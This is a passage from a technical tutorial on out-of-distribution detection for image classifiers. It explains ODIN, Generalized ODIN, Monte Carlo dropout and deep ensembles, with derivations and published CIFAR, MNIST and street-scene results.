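Beyond a certain point, raising T has almost no effect. Liang and colleagues proved that, without the perturbation, the detection error approaches a constant as T grows, and that this constant depends only on how U₁ is distributed among familiar and unfamiliar images. In their experiments, raising T above 100 brought little further improvement.

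At T = 1,000, the scores all lie close to 1/K, or 10% for ten classes, so they can no longer be read as probabilities. Salehi and colleagues distinguish this from calibration, which also divides the logits by a temperature, but a much lower one, chosen so that the classifier's confidence matches how often it is right.

Even at a high temperature, the softmax score depends only on how far the largest logit exceeds each of the others, so it discards the overall level of the logits, which the maximum logit keeps.

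*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes using the mean lead directly as a score, called LogitGap, which needs no temperature or backward pass. The 2017 proof shows that the temperature-scaled score orders images by their mean lead when the temperature is high enough, so the paper's argument that high temperatures lose information by spreading the probabilities too thinly can hardly apply to ranking. Leaving out the smallest logits is a more useful change, because they overlap heavily between familiar and unfamiliar images. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, LogitGap had an average FPR95 of 34.9% across six OOD datasets, against 37.2% for the MSP and 63.8% for ODIN.

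### Why the perturbation helps

For a small ε, the change in the log score is roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of each slope times the shift. ODIN gives every shift the same sign as its slope, so no pixel cancels another. With three pixel values and slopes of 3, −2 and 0.5, the log score rises by 3ε + 2ε + 0.5ε = 5.5ε. In general,

log S(x̃; T) ≈ log S(x; T) + ε ‖∇ₓ log S(x; T)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁, the 1-norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the slopes.

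The perturbation thus raises the score of nearly every image, and it helps only if familiar images gain more. Familiar images did gain more on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, because their gradients had a larger 1-norm than those of most unfamiliar images, even when Liang and colleagues compared images with equal softmax scores. Two images that the MSP can't separate may therefore receive different scores after the perturbation.

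The two parts of ODIN combine neatly. At a high temperature, log S is approximately a constant plus a multiple of U₁, so the final ranking is close to a ranking by

U₁(x) + ε ‖∇ₓU₁(x)‖₁

Suppose two images both have a mean lead of 5, but the absolute slopes of that lead with respect to the pixels sum to 2,000 for one image and 500 for the other. Perturbing them with ε = 0.0014 raises their mean leads to 7.8 and 5.7, respectively. A large T makes the gradient of the softmax score tiny, but ODIN uses only the gradient's signs, so each pixel still moves by the full ε.

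The formula does not explain the observation that familiar images have larger gradients. Liang and colleagues point to adversarial attacks, where small changes to ordinary images also alter the softmax scores a great deal. In *Gradient Short-Circuit*, Gu, Qiao and Li (2025) report a related pattern in the direction of the gradients. Near a familiar image, the directions that strengthen the predicted class are fairly consistent, while near an unfamiliar image they conflict. Their detector suppresses the features that inflate confidence in unfamiliar images and estimates the new logits with a first-order approximation to avoid a second forward pass.

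If ε is too large, the first-order formula no longer holds and detection gets worse. The best ε depends on the network. On most of the OOD datasets, it was 0.0014 for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet and around 0.002 for the CIFAR-100 DenseNet.

### The 2017 results

Liang and colleagues trained a 100-layer DenseNet and a 28-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The networks misclassified about 4% to 5% of test images on CIFAR-10 and 20% to 22% on CIFAR-100. Most of the out-of-distribution images came from TinyImageNet and LSUN, whose photographs are larger than the 32 × 32 pixels that the classifiers expect. The researchers therefore used two versions of each dataset, one with patches cropped from the photographs and one with whole photographs shrunk to size.

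For each OOD dataset, they set aside 1,000 images and tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1,000 with 21 values of ε from 0 to 0.004. They kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 and tested it on the remaining images. Each cell below gives the FPR95 of the MSP, then of ODIN.

| Classifier trained on | Unfamiliar images | DenseNet | Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% → 4.3% | 38.9% → 23.4% |
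| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 40.8% → 7.5% | 45.6% → 25.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN, shrunk | 33.6% → 3.8% | 35.0% → 17.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% → 47.2% | not reported |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, cropped | 67.8% → 17.3% | 66.6% → 43.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 82.2% → 44.3% | 79.2% → 55.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 95.4% → 0.2% | 99.2% → 1.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% → 81.4% | not reported |
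| 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | the other 20 classes | 84.1% → 81.1% | 80.4% → 78.3% |

These were the best published results at the time. The gains look smaller by AUROC in some cases. For example, with the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet and shrunk TinyImageNet, FPR95 fell by almost half, but AUROC rose only from 91.0% to 92.1%. The tuning minimised FPR95, so this is the metric most favourable to ODIN.

ODIN hardly helped when images of known and unknown classes came from the same collection. When CIFAR-100 was split into 80 known and 20 unknown classes, the best temperature on every network was T = 1, with an ε of 0.0002 or less, so the best version of ODIN was almost the plain MSP. Liang and colleagues compared the logits of an apple, a known class, with those of a red pepper, an unknown one. Both images had second and third logits close to the first, so they no longer differed in how far the largest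 logit exceeded the others.

They also measured the statistical distance between datasets with the maximum mean discrepancy, which is near zero for two sets of images drawn from the same distribution. Detection got harder as the distance shrank. For the DenseNet trained on 80 classes, ODIN's FPR95 was 22.7% on cropped TinyImageNet (distance 0.40), 46.3% on shrunk TinyImageNet (0.095) and 81.1% on the 20 held-out classes (0.057).

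Techapanurak and colleagues noticed that the released cropped images have a black frame two pixels wide, which partly explains why they were easier to detect. Removing the frame lowered ODIN's AUROC for the CIFAR-100 DenseNet against cropped TinyImageNet from 94.5% to 88.5%. The MSP's AUROC fell from 83.7% to 79.3%, so ODIN kept a lead of about nine points.

Scores of this kind also depend on the underlying classifier. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, trained a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of about 80%, and its MSP had an AUROC of only 40.7% against LSUN, worse than guessing. Training the network to also be unsure about artificial images close to the edge of the training data reduced the FPR95 of the MSP on LSUN from 86.0% to 60.9% and improved ODIN as well.

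Like the MSP, ODIN also tends to reject in-distribution images that are hard to classify. When the threshold accepted 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images, the DenseNet correctly classified up to 98.5% of the accepted images but only about 82% of the rejected ones.

### What each change contributes

For the CIFAR-10 classifiers, the best settings on cropped LSUN were T = 1,000 and ε = 0, which leaves the pixels unchanged. Liang and colleagues also applied the settings tuned on each OOD dataset to all the others, so the results with the cropped LSUN settings isolate the effect of temperature. These are the FPR95 figures for the DenseNet.

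| Unfamiliar images | MSP | Temperature only | Temperature and perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN scenes | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |

Temperature scaling accounts for most of the improvement. On shrunk TinyImageNet, it accounts for about 26 of the 33 percentage points. Input perturbation then halves the remaining error on three of the datasets but makes detection worse on cropped LSUN. Salehi and colleagues likewise conclude that temperature usually matters more.

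Random noise is an exception. For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the best temperature against Gaussian noise was T = 1, so the perturbation alone reduced the FPR95 from 95.4% to 0.2%.

Later detectors adopted the perturbation too, including an ensemble whose members each treat some of the known classes as unfamiliar during training.

### The objection to the tuning

ODIN's published results use settings chosen with images from the same dataset as the test images. Operators rarely have such images in advance, whether for choosing these settings or the threshold. The experiments used 1,000 images per dataset for tuning, and the results became stable only at about that number.

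Liang and colleagues replied that the choice of tuning images appears unimportant. They cited the experiment in which they exchanged settings between datasets. For the DenseNet, the last column of the table above stays the same whichever OOD dataset provides the tuning images, even pure noise, except for cropped LSUN. The choice mattered somewhat more on the Wide ResNet, where the FPR95 on shrunk TinyImageNet ranged from 25.5% to 32.9%.

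But these datasets are much alike. Apart from the noise, they are photographs from three collections, cropped or shrunk in the same way. Techapanurak and colleagues repeated the test with more varied images, including house numbers (SVHN) and photographs of dishes (Food-101). For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN's AUROC against shrunk TinyImageNet was 97.2% when they tuned it on that dataset and averaged 96.4% when they tuned it on others, which supports the reply. But the AUROC fell from 95.1% to 89.8% against house numbers, and from 92.1% to 87.4% against dishes. Plain MSP, which needs no tuning, reached 90.3% and 89.9%, so ODIN can be slightly worse than the method it was meant to improve when it is tuned on the wrong images.

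The temperature is the less troublesome setting, since any large value gives nearly the same ranking. Most of the risk lies in ε.

### Generalized ODIN

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, set out to remove the need for OOD images. They choose ε using only in-distribution images and replace the fixed temperature with a scaling that the network learns.

To choose ε, they perturb a set of familiar images that they kept out of training, and pick the value that gives these images the highest total score:

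ε* = argmax Σ S(x̃)

The search covers only six perturbation sizes, from 0.0025 to 0.08, and doesn't need image labels. The idea is that a perturbation that greatly raises the scores of familiar images should also widen the gap between their scores and those of unfamiliar images. This isn't guaranteed, because the sum of scores includes no unfamiliar images, and their scores may rise just as much.

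The learned scaling starts from the closed-set assumption. Writing d for "this image is in-distribution", the classifier's output for class y is

p(y | d, x) = p(y, d | x) / p(d | x)

An unfamiliar image may have only a 10% chance of being in-distribution and a 9% chance of being both in-distribution and a dog. The classifier outputs only the ratio of these probabilities, so it labels the image "dog" with 90% confidence. The two low probabilities would have shown that the image is probably out-of-distribution, but they don't appear in the output.

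Hsu and colleagues therefore build each logit as a ratio:

fᵢ(x) = hᵢ(x) / g(x)

The numerator hᵢ measures how well the image's features match class i. In the most robust version, it is the cosine of the angle between the features and the weights of that class. A small extra layer computes the denominator g, a number between 0 and 1, from the same features, and g acts like a temperature that varies from image to image. Training uses the ordinary classification loss. After training, the detector uses the largest hᵢ as its score, without dividing by g.

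Suppose a familiar image has h = (0.9, 0.2) and g = 0.1, and an unfamiliar one has h = (0.45, 0.1) and g = 0.05. Both have logits of 9 and 2 and an MSP of 99.9%, but their largest h values are 0.9 and 0.45. Ideally, training produces this pattern on its own. When an image matches no class well, the network can still reduce its training loss by making g smaller, which leaves h low. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the structure encourages this split but does not ensure it.

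They compared the methods on DenseNets. The table shows each method's FPR95. "ODIN, ID tuning" means ODIN with T = 1,000 and ε chosen by their rule.

| Classifier trained on | Unfamiliar images | MSP | ODIN, OOD tuning | ODIN, ID tuning | Generalized ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 52.6% | 7.6% | 48.1% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 59.5% | 13.8% | 51.3% | 6.0% |
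| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet, shrunk | 77.7% | 57.4% | 40.6% | 6.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 81.1% | 29.4% | 64.7% | 23.0% |

Without OOD images to tune on, ODIN loses nearly all of its advantage over the MSP on CIFAR-10. The size of the loss is uncertain because the figures for OOD tuning come from an earlier paper that used separately trained networks, and the result for ID tuning on shrunk TinyImageNet had a standard deviation of 16 points over three training runs. In one row, ODIN does better without OOD images, which must be due to the different networks or the wider range of ε.

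Generalized ODIN has the lowest FPR95 in every row and uses no OOD images. But it lacks ODIN's main convenience, because its new last layer requires retraining the classifier. It also lowers accuracy slightly, for example from 77.0% to 75.9% for the DenseNet on CIFAR-100.

Techapanurak and colleagues independently developed a very similar design, with cosines in place of logits and a scale that the network predicts for each image. A learned scale is attractive because the best fixed scale differed between datasets in their experiments. Among the fixed scales they tried, the best was 32 for CIFAR-10 and 64 for CIFAR-100. A scale of 128 still gave an AUROC of 94.8% on CIFAR-100 but only 62.0% on CIFAR-10.

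Hsu and colleagues also tested separately how well these methods detect new styles and new classes. They used DomainNet, which shows the same 345 classes in several styles, including photographs and sketches, and trained a classifier on photographs of 173 classes. Against quick drawings of those 173 classes, the AUROC was 78.8% for the MSP, 96.4% for ODIN with ID tuning and 96.9% for Generalized ODIN. Against photographs of the other 172 classes, the order reversed, with 75.1% for the MSP, 69.9% for ODIN and 69.8% for Generalized ODIN. Both ODIN methods were therefore very good at detecting a change of style, but worse than the MSP at detecting a new class in the same style. In most of the earlier tests, the unfamiliar images differed from the training images in both class and style, so part of ODIN's success there may have come from the difference in style.

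## Monte Carlo dropout

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) and ODIN both score an image with a single set of trained weights. Other weights might fit the training images about as well but give different predictions for an unfamiliar image. Bayesian methods average the predictions of many plausible sets of weights and treat disagreement among them as a sign of epistemic uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) approximates this average with a single network trained with dropout, a common technique for reducing overfitting.

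### Averaging over plausible weights

A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior p(W), a probability distribution over the weights W before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines it with the training images X and their labels Y:

p(W | X, Y) = p(Y | X, W) · p(W) / p(Y | X)

The result is the posterior, which favours weights that explain the labels well and were plausible to begin with. To classify a new image x, the Bayesian average weights each prediction by the posterior:

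p(y | x, X, Y) = ∫ p(y | x, W) · p(W | X, Y) dW

Suppose only two sets of weights were possible, with posterior probabilities of 70% and 30%. If the first gives "dog" a probability of 95% and the second gives it 20%, the averaged probability is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 72.5%.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a deep network. The small digit classifier in Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments has over 300,000 weights. Even if each weight could take only ten values, the denominator p(Y | X) would be a sum of more than 10^300,000 terms, one for each combination of weights. The integral has no exact formula either, because the network's output depends on its weights in too complicated a way. Researchers therefore replace the posterior with a simpler distribution that they can sample from.

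### Keeping dropout on

During training, dropout sets each unit to zero with probability r, choosing again each time the network processes an image. This reduces overfitting because the network can't rely on any single unit. Many implementations multiply the remaining units by 1/(1 − r) so that the next layer receives the same total, on average, as it would without dropout. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training.

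Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on:

1. The network processes the image x with a random set of units at zero, and the softmax gives a list of class probabilities.

2. The network repeats this T times, with a new random set of units each time.

3. The prediction is the average of the T lists, p̄ = (1/T) Σₜ p⁽ᵗ⁾, where p⁽ᵗ⁾ is the list from pass t.

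A detector can then use the MSP of p̄, its negated entropy, or a measure of how much the passes disagree.

A small example shows what the random passes add. Suppose a network has two classes, cat and dog, and uses dropout only on the four features that feed its last layer. Each feature contributes to the difference between the logits, "cat" minus "dog". In both images below, the contributions add up to 4, so the images have the same MSP with dropout off. With r = 0.5, each pass keeps a random subset of the features and doubles their contributions.

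| Contributions of the four features | MSP with dropout off | MSP averaged over all 16 possible subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 98.2% | 93.2% |
| 4, 3, −2, −1 | 98.2% | 74.1% |

In the first image, every feature supports "cat", so no subset favours "dog". In the second, the features conflict, and 3 of the 16 subsets favour "dog". An unfamiliar image that combines features in unusual ways may resemble the second case. In general, if cⱼ is the contribution of feature j, the variance of the lead across passes is

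r/(1 − r) · Σⱼ cⱼ²

which is 4 for the first image and 30 for the second.

Dropout in the last layer can't help with feature overlap, because two images with the same features get the same distribution of predictions. Dropout in earlier layers varies the features themselves and could in principle separate the two images.

### Why this counts as approximate Bayesian inference

Earlier work had already averaged over dropout passes. Gal and Ghahramani contributed the argument that ordinary dropout training already fits an approximation to a posterior. They framed it in terms of deep Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions, but it also applies to networks with a distribution over their weights. The argument uses variational inference, which searches a simple family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior.

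1. The family, q(W), comes from dropout. Each layer has a learned weight matrix M. A random draw from q sets some columns of M to zero, which has the same effect as dropping the units that feed those columns.

2. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from the posterior. It is zero when the two are identical. Bayes' rule splits it into

   KL(q ‖ posterior) = −E[log p(Y | X, W)] + KL(q ‖ prior) + log p(Y | X)

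   where E is the average over draws of W from q. The last term is the one that nobody can compute, but it doesn't depend on q, so the search can ignore it.

3. A single random draw per training image gives an unbiased estimate of the first term. That is the usual classification loss after one pass with dropout.

4. With a standard Gaussian prior, KL(q ‖ prior) is approximately a constant plus (1 − r)/2 times the sum of the squared entries of M, written ‖M‖².

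After division by the number of training images N, the quantity to minimise is

average classification loss + ((1 − r)/2N) · ‖M‖²

This is the loss of a network trained with dropout and weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. The weights that minimise this loss also define the best q in the family.

The derivation requires dropout before every layer of weights. Image classifiers often have it only near the end, so their earlier layers keep a single fixed set of weights. The weight decay must also match the prior and the size of the training set.

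The approximation in step 4 assumes a large number of hidden units. It also replaces the exact zeros of dropout with very narrow Gaussian distributions, because the KL divergence from a continuous prior tends to infinity as their width shrinks to zero. In the 2015 appendix to their paper, Gal and Ghahramani argue that a computer's limited precision makes the diverging term a large constant, which doesn't affect the best weights. This justifies the training procedure, but it makes the size of the divergence a poor measure of how good the approximation is. If the family of approximating distributions is poor, even its best member can be far from the posterior, so a failure of MC dropout doesn't necessarily mean that exact Bayesian averaging would fail.

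Gal and Ghahramani also warn in their appendix that the uncertainty is not calibrated. Its scale depends on the network and the dataset, so a standard deviation of 5 may be unusually large for one model and small for another. They recommend comparing the uncertainty for each new input with the uncertainties for the training data, much as operators set a detector's threshold from familiar images.

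### The rotated digit

To illustrate the method on images, Gal and Ghahramani trained LeNet, an early convolutional network, on the MNIST digits, with a dropout rate of 0.5 before the last layer only. They then rotated a picture of the digit 1 in steps to make 12 images and ran each through the network 100 times.

The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the upright digit, the logit for "1" was well above the others in every pass. For the middle images, the ranges of the leading logits overlapped, and the softmax probability of a class could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Gal and Ghahramani argue that a system should ask a person to label such an image instead of accepting the answer 5.

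The passes agreed much better on the most rotated images, which the network classified as sevens, so strong rotation didn't always produce high uncertainty. The experiment also changed the orientation of the images rather than introducing a new class, and Gal and Ghahramani reported no AUROC or other detection rate for it. A later direct comparison with ensembles used the printed letters of notMNIST.

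Another of their experiments shows that the spread need not keep growing as inputs move away from the training data. They trained networks on measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and tested them well beyond the training period. Without dropout at test time, a ReLU network confidently predicted a senseless value. With MC dropout, the average prediction was also poor, but predictions varied widely between passes. In a network that used the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off for large inputs, the spread stayed bounded.

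A ReLU classifier with Monte Carlo dropout can still give a wrong prediction with near-100% confidence, even as the spread in its logits grows. Each pass uses an ordinary ReLU network, so the theorem of Hein and colleagues applies, and scaling up the input eventually makes nearly every pass assign a probability close to 100% to some class. The averaged MSP stays below 100% only if the passes predict different classes. If 70 of 100 passes predict "dog" and 30 predict "cat", it levels off at 70%.

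### Splitting the predictive entropy

Repeated passes can help to tell hard examples of known classes from out-of-distribution images, because the entropy H of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/T) Σₜ H(p⁽ᵗ⁾) + I

The average entropy of the individual passes estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which remains whichever weights are used. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the predicted class and the weights, and estimates epistemic uncertainty. It equals the average KL divergence of the individual predictions from p̄, so it is zero only when all the passes give the same probabilities.

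Here are four cases with two classes and two passes, using natural logarithms.

| Pass 1 | Pass 2 | MSP of the average | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

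The last three rows have the same averaged prediction, so its MSP and entropy are also the same for all three. An ambiguous digit should produce the second row, since every plausible network would give it a low-confidence prediction. An image unlike anything in the training set should ideally produce the third or fourth row.

*Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernandez-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) used such a division to choose informative examples for further training. The division suits this task because more data can reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty. Mutual information can miss unfamiliar images, however, because it is zero whenever all the passes agree. If every pass gives an unfamiliar image probabilities of 50% and 50%, the image looks familiar by mutual information, although total entropy would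 flag it.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in street scenes

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, tested whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty behave differently on real images. Their networks predicted each pixel's class or its distance from the camera. Kendall and Gal estimated epistemic uncertainty from 50 forward passes with a dropout rate of 0.2. For aleatoric uncertainty, they had the network predict how noisy its own outputs were instead of using the entropy split above.

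For the classification task, the models were trained on all or part of the 367 training images in CamVid, a set of street scenes, and tested on its 233 test images or on NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes. The figures are averages over all pixels.

| Training images | Test images | Aleatoric entropy | Epistemic variance of the logits (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 0.106 | 1.96 |
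| half of CamVid | CamVid | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| all of CamVid | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| a quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| all of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

Epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, and for the fully trained network it was almost nine times as high indoors as on the street. Kendall and Gal conclude that detecting unfamiliar situations requires epistemic uncertainty, because aleatoric uncertainty doesn't rise on them. Their depth results support this, since aleatoric variance was 0.485 on familiar scenes and 0.461 on unfamiliar ones. But in the classification task, aleatoric entropy more than doubled indoors, so a detector that discards the aleatoric part may lose useful information.

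Rooms are also very different from streets, so the test gives little evidence about near-OOD images. An average over all pixels doesn't show how often a single image of a room would score as more familiar than a single image of a street.

The depth results also show why uncertainty values from different networks are hard to compare. A network trained on a quarter of the outdoor dataset Make3D had an epistemic variance of 7.73 on familiar scenes, higher than the 4.87 that a network trained on the whole dataset had on unfamiliar indoor scenes.

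### The objection that dropout doesn't learn from more data

A posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates. For example, with a uniform prior on a coin's chance of heads, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.14 after 5 heads in 10 tosses and 0.05 after 50 heads in 100. In MC dropout, however, the engineer chooses the dropout rate, and the formula for the variance of the lead contains this rate but not the number of training images.

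In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer prove that the distribution of predictions under a fixed dropout rate need not narrow as the dataset grows. If every training example is copied many times, the average loss stays the same, so the same weights remain optimal and the distribution of predictions doesn't change. A Bayesian who treated the copies as new observations would become much more certain. Osband and colleagues admit that the case is somewhat contrived. Their proof also keeps the weight decay fixed, whereas the variational derivation divides it by N, the number of training examples. Weaker weight decay would change the weights, but the same share of units would still drop out in every pass.

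Kendall and Gal's results show that the spread across dropout passes can shrink with more training data even at a fixed dropout rate. With four times as many training images, the epistemic variance fell by 31% for street scenes and by 64% for depth estimation. The spread can shrink because the weights adapt, as training penalises every pass that misclassifies a training image. In simple statistical models, though, four times the data would reduce the posterior variance by about 75%.

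The defenders of MC dropout accept part of the criticism. In *Concrete Dropout* (2017), Gal, Hron and Kendall call the fixed rate a degeneracy, because the network can then reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which must also fit the data. They say the rate has to be tuned and should approach zero as the amount of data grows without limit. Trying many rates takes a lot of computation for large networks, so they learn the rate together with the weights. To do this, they replace the on-or-off choice for each unit with a number between 0 and 1 that varies smoothly with the rate.

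The training objective used to learn the dropout rate includes a term that pushes the rate towards 0.5, and its influence shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of data points. On artificial data scattered around a straight line, the learned rates started near 0.5 in every layer with 10 data points and fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. Epistemic uncertainty also fell. The rates moved in the right direction but were still far from zero, even though 10,000 points are plenty for locating a straight line. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the rate improves the approximation, but note that there is no guarantee about how fast the error shrinks.

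The objection matters most when the size of the uncertainty guides a decision, as in the reinforcement learning problems that Osband and colleagues study, where an agent must judge whether it has explored enough. For image detection with a fixed network, the spread only needs to be larger on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Training pushes the passes toward similar predictions on familiar images, which can produce a useful ranking even if the spread is too wide everywhere. But nothing in the training loss makes the predictions differ on unfamiliar images.

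### The cost of repeated passes

MC dropout adds no computation to training, but it multiplies the computation for each image by the number of passes. Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel and so take no longer than a single pass. Kendall and Gal found this difficult with their DenseNet, which has dropout throughout, because the graphics card ran out of memory. One pass over a 640 × 480 image took 150 milliseconds, and 50 passes often took 50 times as long, or about 7.5 seconds. If only the last few layers contain dropout, the network can compute the earlier layers once and repeat only the last few, but all the passes then share the same early features.

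Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw their carbon dioxide graphs, and found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate of the average prediction. The estimate of mutual information is more sensitive to the number of passes. With T passes it can't exceed log T, so a single pass always gives zero, and on average it is too low.

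## Ensembles of separately trained networks

Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) draws many predictions from one trained network, whereas a deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights and averages their probabilities. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed deep ensembles as an easier way to estimate uncertainty than Bayesian methods. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, still call deep ensembles the gold standard, but other researchers doubt that they offer anything a single larger network lacks.

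### The recipe

1. Each of M networks starts from its own random weights. The recommended M is 5.

2. Each network trains on the whole training set, in its own random order, with a loss that is a proper scoring rule.

3. Optionally, each network also trains on slightly altered copies of the images, which is known as adversarial training.

4. For a new image, the ensemble's prediction is the plain average p̄ = (1/M) Σₘ p⁽ᵐ⁾, where p⁽ᵐ⁾ is the list of class probabilities from network m.

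A detector can then use the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of p̄ or its negated entropy.

A scoring rule scores predicted probabilities against the true label. It is proper if no prediction gets a better average score than the true probabilities. The usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label, is already a proper scoring rule, so most classifiers need no change. For example, suppose that 80% of the digits with a certain ambiguous shape are 1s and 20% are 7s. The loss on these digits averages 0.50 for a network that predicts 80% and 20%, and 0.93 for one that predicts 99% and 1%. However, training with this loss encourages accurate probabilities only on images like those in the training set, because the loss is never computed on unfamiliar ones.

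Older ensemble methods often gave each member a different random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement. Such a sample contains about 63% of the distinct images, since the chance that N draws from N images miss a given image is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, or about 37% for large N. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that sampling this way made their ensembles worse. Deep networks benefit from more data, and the members already differed enough because of their random starting weights and data order.

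For adversarial training, they shifted each pixel by 1% of its range in the direction that raises the loss, kept the label, and trained on both versions of the image. This is meant to make predictions change smoothly around the training images. Adversarial training improved the probabilities on MNIST for ensembles of every size. On SVHN it helped a single network slightly, but the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew.

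Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe their method as non-Bayesian. A Bayesian average assumes that one of the candidate models is right and gives that model more weight as data accumulate, while an ensemble always weights its members equally. However, *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (Hoffmann and Elster, 2021) interprets an ensemble as a crude approximation to the posterior. The ensemble represents the distribution by a few points, each at a separate local peak. Many other approximations describe the area around one peak in more detail but miss the others.

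### Why the members should disagree about unfamiliar images

A network's random initialization influences which of the many suitable sets of weights it reaches. Training pushes all ensemble members towards the same answers on familiar images, but the loss does not require them to agree on other images.

Suppose that five digit classifiers process a printed letter B. Three give 95% to "8" and 5% to "3", and the other two give the reverse. Each network has an MSP of 95%, but the MSP of their averaged prediction is only (3 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.05)/5 = 59%. If all five give 98% to the correct class of a real digit, the averaged prediction also has an MSP of 98%. The MSPs of the two images therefore differ by 39 percentage points for the ensemble, but by only three for each member, so the ensemble can separate the images more easily.

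In general, the MSP of the average can't exceed the average of the members' MSPs:

maxᵢ p̄ᵢ ≤ (1/M) Σₘ maxᵢ pᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾

The two sides are equal whenever all the members have the same top class. Averaging therefore can't correct a mistake that every member makes. If all five networks give 98% to "1" for a printed letter I, so does the ensemble. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that their digit networks agreed most on this letter, which resembles a 1.

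Ensemble members with the same design and training images are likely to make the same mistakes, because they may all learn to ignore the same information. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that, in networks that process graphs rather than images, independently trained members converged to very similar predictions, even on shifted data where their errors grew. *Diversifying Deep Ensembles* (2023) describes one remedy, a loss that makes image classifiers base their predictions on different regions of the picture, so that they are less likely to rely on the same misleading detail.

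### The 2016 experiments

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks with three layers of 200 units on the MNIST digits, then tested them on the printed letters of notMNIST. They compared deep ensembles with MC dropout, using as many dropout passes as networks in the ensemble. Both methods correctly gave low entropy on digits. On letters, adding networks to the ensemble raised entropy much faster than adding dropout passes did. Many letters still had near-zero entropy under MC dropout, meaning that the averaged prediction put almost all its probability on one digit.

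The result was similar for networks trained on SVHN's house numbers and tested on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. The researchers also trained networks on only the dog categories of ImageNet and used the other categories as unfamiliar images. Larger ensembles were less confident about these images. That test did not include MC dropout.

The evidence from all three pairings consists of histograms of entropy or MSP, with no AUROC or FPR95. Entropy that rises with ensemble size is weak evidence of better detection by itself. Because entropy is concave, adding networks on average raises the entropy of the averaged prediction, or leaves it unchanged, for both familiar and unfamiliar images. Detection improves only if entropy rises more for unfamiliar images. The histograms suggest that it did, but they don't show how many letters a detector would accept at a threshold that keeps 95% of the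 digits.

The comparison with MC dropout also depends on the dropout rate, which was 0.1 in the MNIST experiments. With the same features, a rate of 0.1 gives the logits only a ninth of the variance that a rate of 0.5 does. Low variation between passes makes confident predictions on letters more likely. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried a rate of 0.5 on MNIST, but it performed worse.

An experiment that mixed digits with letters came closer to measuring detection. It measured accuracy on images whose MSP exceeded a chosen level, counting every accepted letter as an error. Accuracy remained low for MC dropout even at high confidence levels, while ensembles did much better. But the test applied the same probability threshold to both methods, which favours the method with lower probabilities overall. Setting each method's threshold from familiar images would remove that advantage.

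Ensembles also improve ordinary classification. On ImageNet with all its classes, a single network misclassified 22.2% of test images, an ensemble of two 20.5%, five 19.1% and ten 18.7%. Five networks thus gave nearly nine-tenths of the improvement that ten did.

### Leave-out ensembles

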